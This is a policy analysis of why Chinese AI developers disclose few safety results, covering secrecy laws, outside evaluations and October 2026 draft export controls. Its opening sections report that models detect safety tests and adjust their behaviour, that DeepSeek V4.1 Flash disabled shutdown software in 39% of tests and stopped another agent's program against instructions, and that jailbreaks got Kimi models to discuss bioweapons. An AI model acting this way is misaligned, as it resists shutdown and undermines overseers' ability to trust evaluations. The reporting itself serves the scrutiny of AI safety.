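Some models recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results less reliable. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. GLM-5.1 did so in 39% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in nearly 80%, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a similar ability in leading Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência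 artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

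The 39% is close to the 40% that Concordia AI found for V4 Pro without guardrails, but both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise the tests. This could distort the figures in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects signs of a test, or break the rules because it treats the situation as a game. The fall to 2% is probably the most practical finding, since a user can add the same instruction.

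Fangcun also found that the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though it had been told not to interfere. But Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, insisted in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that the company had not identified problems specific to DeepSeek and wanted to highlight ones common to large models. Fangcun names the model but, like CAICT with its anonymous ratings, is reluctant to single out a Chinese developer.

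### How the developers responded

Kimi K2.6 withstood an old, well-known jailbreak when Neo Research tried it. But in July 2026 the security company Mindgard got past the restrictions on both K2.6 and K3 Swarm, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations, though Mindgard did not establish whether the information would have worked. Moonshot told the BBC in September that it was investigating the findings internally and discussing them with Mindgard, and that it welcomed third-party testing.

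Moonshot gave more detail about cyberattacks in October, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed hacking-related data from its training material and reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's own cyber test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the results. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot had only slowed the growth of this ability.

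Filtering the training data suits an open model better than training it to refuse, because people who download the model can remove refusals but would have to teach it any missing skills. Moonshot published its scores before releasing the weights, which it planned to do by 4 November. The release would let outsiders check the 81.0%, but they could not check the 90.5% unless Moonshot also released the unfiltered version. Without Moonshot's disclosure, outside tests would not have revealed that internal model's score.

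The order of events suggests that foreign tests may have influenced Moonshot, but doesn't prove that they did. China had also published draft export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the announcement. Moonshot must have begun filtering its data before then, so the draft can't explain the filtering unless officials had warned the company in advance. The draft could explain why Moonshot chose to advertise the results.

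DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's findings. Fangcun had used the public interface and received no funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek. In November, Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had paid for, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. The two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

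Concordia AI compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the August version's dangerous capabilities remained below the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested:

- **Cyber offence:** The model can help users find and exploit weaknesses, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
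- **Biology:** It exceeds human baselines on selected benchmarks and may make some dual-use laboratory work easier.
- **Chemistry:** It has substantial knowledge, though less than the strongest models in the comparison.
- **Manipulation:** Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more often than before, but less often than the other models.
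- **Loss of control:** It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods.

Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's defences. Guardrails raised the scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points.

DeepSeek now has a public assessment of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks for one named model, published about three months after the model's release. SemiAnalysis had found no such assessment for any major Chinese developer's models released up to mid-September.

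DeepSeek contributed money and promised not to interfere, but apparently shared no inside information. Concordia AI tested the model through an interface, without access to its internal workings, much as Fangcun had done for free. The results therefore don't cover DeepSeek's training runs, unreleased versions or incidents. Concordia AI also offers consulting and may want more developers as clients, though it did publish the unflattering shutdown result.

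Other companies have started to use outside evaluators. Metro Libre reports that Tencent worked with Fangcun and an Israeli-American start-up, Alice, to review the risks of its Hy4 model, and that Z.ai worked with Concordia AI in September. If these arrangements spread, developers may feel less need to publish their own results. For a finished model, readers would lose little and might gain, because a developer cannot omit bad results from a report it cannot edit. They would lose more if the evaluator's report also replaced details such as Moonshot's unfiltered score.

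Governments might also make the results easier to compare. Dnoticias.pt reported that before the November 2026 Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China and the United States would share methods for evaluating advanced models. Neither country mentioned sharing methods in its statement after the summit. Even with shared methods, a foreign user could not compare CAICT's ratings with CAISI's until CAICT named the models it rated.

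## How much of the silence the law explains

The Chinese rules in force before October 2026 explain only a small part of what developers have not disclosed abroad. One bars developers from giving most foreigners details of unfixed software flaws, and others probably make companies wary of giving raw records to foreign institutions. But companies also omit ordinary results, such as refusal rates, that no rule plausibly covers.

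### The rules against the record

Chinese developers mostly publish neither mild nor dangerous results, which suggests that the State Secrets Law is not the main obstacle. If it were, they would routinely publish the mild results and hold back the dangerous ones. The few launch-day results in the SemiAnalysis count divide almost evenly between behaviour and dangerous capabilities. Developers rarely publish refusal rates, even though a company normally has to measure one for its government filing before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public.

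The silence on biology fits the secrecy explanation better than the silence on other subjects does. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 update has no chapter on biology, and CAICT left it out of its November 2025 report. But in November 2026 Concordia AI published biology and chemistry findings on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in work DeepSeek paid for. If officials regard such findings as secret, they don't do so consistently.

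Secrecy reviews would also delay publication, but so would late testing, so the late results in the count support neither explanation over the other.

The rule protecting work secrets may explain why the government doesn't publish its copies of test results and incident reports. But the rule doesn't stop a company from publishing figures it measured itself.

The Anti-Espionage Law should have reduced direct dealings with foreigners more than open publication, and some evidence fits this. All the security partners known to have tested GLM-5.3 for Z.ai before its weights were released were Chinese, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. But Z.ai answered it twice, and signed the Seoul commitments ten months after the revised law took effect in July 2023. Moonshot discussed jailbreaks of its models with Mindgard, and Tencent worked with an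 Israeli-American start-up. It is hard to tell whether disclosure fell after the revision, because companies had disclosed few dangerous-capability results before it. The law is most likely to have an effect when a government-backed evaluator abroad asks for test logs or unreleased models, but a refusal would seldom become public.

The rules on important data would explain the silence only if an official notice named AI test results as important data. Z.ai cited no such notice when it told the Future of Life Institute why it had kept its plan for controlling advanced AI private. The thresholds for personal information are consistent with companies publishing few raw transcripts, but they cannot explain why companies also publish so few summary scores. Xiaomi did publish extracts from its agents' reasoning during training, which presumably contained no customer conversations, and it also released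 the training environments.

The technology export catalogue is the rule that fits the record least. It should have kept weights and training methods in China while letting test scores out, and Chinese companies did roughly the opposite. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. Chinese companies still kept releasing their weights.

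According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun's *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), officials have paid closer attention to AI exports since 2025 and no longer look only at changes of ownership. But the case that ChinaTalk (2026) describes did concern ownership. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and a security review led by China's planning agency ended in the deal's reversal. Other companies would learn from this to be careful about selling themselves to Americans, but they would learn little about whether to publish a jailbreak rate.

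The 2021 vulnerability regulations are the exception, because they directly block the disclosure of a useful kind of evidence, the unfixed flaws that a model has found in other companies' software.

### Three comparisons

Chinese developers disclose very different amounts under the same national laws. DeepSeek has said more than MiniMax about training failures and less than Z.ai about governance, so the three are probably not all following the same legal instruction.

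This comparison rules out a uniform ban that everyone obeys, but companies may still face uneven pressure. Officials may watch a famous company more closely than an obscure one, and companies with classified contracts have duties that others lack. DeepSeek was reportedly told not to speak to the media without approval, an instruction that may not have applied to its competitors. Companies' lawyers may also disagree about what a vague rule covers.

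Companies outside China can disclose as little as Chinese ones. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, France's Mistral scored 0.33 out of 4.0 and America's xAI scored 0.65, compared with 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.88 for Z.ai. Chinese secrecy law can't explain the Mistral and xAI scores, so other causes are evidently enough to produce a score this low, and DeepSeek's low score is not evidence of a legal obstacle.

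The scores measure disclosure only roughly, and Mistral and xAI are a selective comparison, since Anthropic earned a C+ while all three Chinese companies in the index scored below 1.0. The comparison shows that a company can disclose this little without being subject to Chinese law, but not that Chinese companies would disclose as little if the law didn't apply to them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, has twice published tests on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A state-backed lab is unlikely to have broken a general ban twice, so the law probably doesn't prohibit all publication on these subjects.

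The laboratory may get clearance more easily than a private company. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro partly addresses this concern, because Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise and covered the same three subjects. But the laboratory tested models that were already on the market, and Concordia AI also tested a released model from the outside, so neither publication is a precedent for a developer that wants to reveal what it found in an unreleased model.

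### Other reasons to say little

Chinese law does not require developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests. Developers file the results of the chatbot tests that the regulator requires, so they would probably publish more if it required that too. But OpenAI and Anthropic began issuing safety documents before any law required it, so the lack of a requirement does not explain why Chinese companies choose to stay silent.

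Chinese developers may also have little safety work to report. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing, but the security research firm Irregular later found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found that relatively simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards.

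Z.ai's tests may have missed weaknesses that outsiders found easily, leaving the company little to disclose about them. Or Z.ai may have found the weaknesses, released the model anyway and kept the results to itself. The first possibility fits the hurried releases that Interconnects describes and the compliance-minded approach to safety that Asia Society found.

Commercial interests help explain why Z.ai publicised GLM-5.3's ability to find bugs and why DeepSeek kept quiet about its data sources. But DeepSeek also published an unflattering jailbreak rate, so engineers or journal referees can sometimes overcome those interests.

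Some companies may be deferring to officials even though no rule requires it. Z.ai's apparent plan to tell only its regulator about an unacceptable risk could be a sign of this, as could the reluctance of Fangcun and CAICT to single out Chinese developers. A company that wants licences, contracts or computing power has good reason to defer even if no official threatens it.

American policy gives Chinese developers another reason to keep quiet. In 2026 senior US officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of using fabricated grounds. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* calls the ministry's statement the first direct Chinese government response to the claim that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi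 K3. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies alleged distillation on an "industrial scale" in an advisory, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

In that climate, a company's frank account of its training data could be used as evidence against it. DeepSeek once volunteered that some of its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and its lawyers might now advise against repeating that disclosure. A high score for hacking or biology could also help American officials argue for a ban. But Moonshot, the company at the centre of the accusations, published its models' hacking scores the month after the advisory. Developers' silence also goes back to 2021, well before this dispute, although American trade blacklists are older.

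Little testing and the lack of a duty to disclose probably explain more of the silence than any other factor, because together they account for missing refusal rates as well as missing biology results. Commercial caution affects which existing results companies publish. Deference and fear of sanctions are harder to measure. They probably matter most for a company's worst findings, which secrecy law is also most likely to cover.

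### Deterrence that leaves no case behind

All of this evidence comes from disclosures that someone chose to make. Suppose ten companies each have an alarming result and nine withhold it on legal advice. Outsiders see only the tenth company's paper and conclude that the law permits publication. A vague rule can therefore suppress a great deal without anyone being prosecuted, and the more cautious companies are, the less evidence of suppression outsiders see.

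In the two episodes that most resemble enforcement, Log4j and Z.ai's ledger, officials did not openly punish anyone for publishing an AI safety finding abroad. The ministry suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had failed to tell the government about a software flaw, and Z.ai's ledger was taken down without any public order. These episodes can't establish that no such punishment has ever happened, and a lack of known prosecutions would prove little, because Chinese courts hear state-secrets cases in private and officials can ask by phone for a web page to be removed.

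Deterrence on a large scale should still leave some traces:

- Companies would edit or remove material after publishing it, particularly where it came close to a vague legal line.
- Several companies would go quiet on the same subject at about the same time, after a new rule or a warning.
- Chinese partners and state bodies would continue to receive information that foreigners had stopped getting.
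- Former employees abroad would describe results that lawyers had held back.
- Milder results would keep appearing, because lawyers would have less reason to object to them.

Z.ai's record fits the first and third of these, because the company took down a page that came close to a legal limit and now promises to send its findings to state databases.

The timing could also point to official pressure. In a question-and-answer statement of 16 October, the Commerce Ministry said it had consulted industry associations and listened to major companies before publishing its draft export controls. The draft would restrict AI technology for finding vulnerabilities. There is no evidence that Z.ai was among those companies, but if it was, it could have known about the planned restriction before it removed the ledger.

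The other signs that would be expected if the law caused the silence are missing or contradicted. Moonshot published hacking scores in October, so the industry did not stop disclosing cyber risks all at once. Z.ai kept working with outside evaluators, including Concordia AI in September. Developers still rarely publish milder results, which a lawyer worried about secrecy would have little reason to block. The record is decent evidence that one fairly specific rule can deter one kind of disclosure, but weak evidence that vague secrecy law has silenced developers in general.

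The ledger also left a trace only because Z.ai had published it first. If a company's lawyers had stopped a similar page before launch, nobody outside would have known to look for it. The best evidence of such cases would be testimony from former staff or internal legal advice that surfaced in a foreign court case.

Chinese developers rarely publish even mild safety results, which also suggests that fear of the law is holding back few alarming ones. Whatever keeps a company from publishing a harmless refusal rate would probably keep it from publishing an alarming biology result too, even if China repealed the State Secrets Law. The law can deter only companies that would otherwise publish. There are probably few of them today, but there would be more if customers or foreign regulators began to demand safety results.

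### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a law firm founded in Beijing, counts six AI technologies whose export the draft would prohibit and 17 that would need a licence.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, as Global Times' opinion article *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) confirmed two days later. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal, but it also described the consultation as if it were still open, so the law firm may have written it some weeks earlier. The catalogue was probably still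 a draft in early December.

For large models, the licence requirement would apply to "core technology", which includes weights, saved versions from training, source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. ChinaTalk explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three tests:

- **Computing:** Its training used at least 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have done so, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.
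- **Size:** It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **Ranking:** It is in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, use, training efficiency or safety.

The ranking test could apply to fairly small models. Colville notes that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash topped OpenRouter's ranking of most-used models, although the draft doesn't specify which rankings count. A model might even need a licence for ranking among the ten safest in the world, which gives its developer a slight reason to keep good safety scores off public leaderboards.

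Training data can also bring a model of any size under the draft. Exporting a model trained on important data would need a licence, and exporting one trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be illegal. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this applies even if the data never leave China. A model is excluded from the important-data entry if the data are lawfully public, or if they make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets further conditions, for example that the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers.

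#### The cyber entries

The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts to defences and alters code to escape detection. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would cover technology that meets specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville says the criteria include escaping sandboxes and self-replication, two of the abilities that loss-of-control tests measure. AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities would need only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

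It is hard to say whether a general-purpose model can itself be prohibited "technology", because a model such as GLM-5.3 both writes working attacks and summarises emails. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that it may matter whether a system is specifically or mainly aimed at sensitive targets, which would leave out most chatbots. If officials considered only what a model can do, however, a strong open-weight model could fall under the ban, in which case its developer could not lawfully release the weights abroad.

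#### Registration and the secrecy question

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the 40 technologies, including exports they had begun but not completed by 16 October. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses a foreigner to use it, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can specify further cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration differs from licensing because its purpose is to show the government what companies are exporting.

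ChinaTalk reports that the form covers the recipient, the user, the end use and the technology's secrecy grade. It also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases and to code that companies in the same corporate group share with each other.

The secrecy question links two legal regimes that had mostly operated separately. An engineer who posts model weights online may never have asked whether they were classified as secret. Now someone at the company has to answer that question on a government form, and a cautious manager might consult the secrecy authorities first. The answer for most commercial models is presumably "none", and giving it creates a dated record that the company considered the matter, which might help if an official later objected to the release.

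Registration apparently hasn't delayed releases for long. On 22 October, China's state broadcaster said on a social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If so, the whole process took at most six days. State media had an interest in reporting that it went smoothly, and the broadcaster didn't reveal what the companies wrote on the form.

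#### A paper, a set of weights and an unpublished test

The draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. It also proposes automatic licences for restricted technology in some cases, including open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Akin describes these licences as available only for restricted technology, not prohibited technology.

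Taken together, the provisions would probably work as follows:

| What goes abroad | Under the draft catalogue | Registration since 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety paper with scores and conclusions | Free | Not needed |
| A paper with a working method on the prohibited list | Banned, unless the method is already public | Unclear |
| Weights of a model that no entry covers | Free | Not needed |
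| Weights of a model above a threshold, released openly | Automatic licence | Probably needed |
| Scores from an unpublished cyber test | Free | Not needed |
| The tools or attack code from that test | Licence or ban, depending on what they can do | Needed if the company licenses or transfers them |

The law would allow an ordinary safety paper, because it describes a model without giving anyone the means to build or use it. DeepSeek could publish its jailbreak rates, and the Shanghai laboratory could publish its risk ratings. The law is less clear about a paper that discloses a new technique. The exemption covers technology that has "entered" the public domain, so it applies to a first publication only if publishing itself counts as entry. The ministry's list of automatic licences mentions open-source releases but not papers. Officials may well intend to cover both, since they say they want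 to encourage academic exchange.

Weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3's, would be exempt. A larger successor would need an automatic licence, so its release would depend on how readily the ministry granted one. The ministry promises clearance almost at once, but Colville finds no established procedure for technology and notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the priority is monitoring rather than obstruction, but that the ministries could later use the same mechanism to delay or block a release. Colville also told the South China Morning Post that the requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud providers (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

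An unpublished cyber test would be the hardest of the three to share. If a developer sent a foreign institute its test software, the model's attack code and a log of each attempt for a confidential check, the public-domain exemption would not apply because nothing would be public. An automatic licence for joint research might cover the restricted parts, but attack code good enough to meet the prohibited thresholds could not be sent at all. Sharing any unfixed flaws in the log would also break the vulnerability regulations. The developer could publish its restricted tools more easily than it could show them privately to one expert.

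Foreign evaluators would still have another way to test models. The Commerce Ministry says that letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface is not an export of the technology. A developer could therefore keep an unreleased model on its servers in China and let a foreign institute run its own tests on it remotely, though the institute would not see the developer's logs.

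The draft can't explain the silence up to September 2026, because it didn't exist yet, although advance consultation may have influenced a few decisions that summer. It could lead companies to disclose less in future, even though it doesn't cover test scores. A company that published its model's high scores for writing malware, escaping sandboxes or copying itself would be providing evidence that the model belongs on the prohibited list, so its lawyers might prefer that nobody ran the tests. A company in Moonshot's position has the opposite incentive, because it can advertise training that lowered its model's hacking score.
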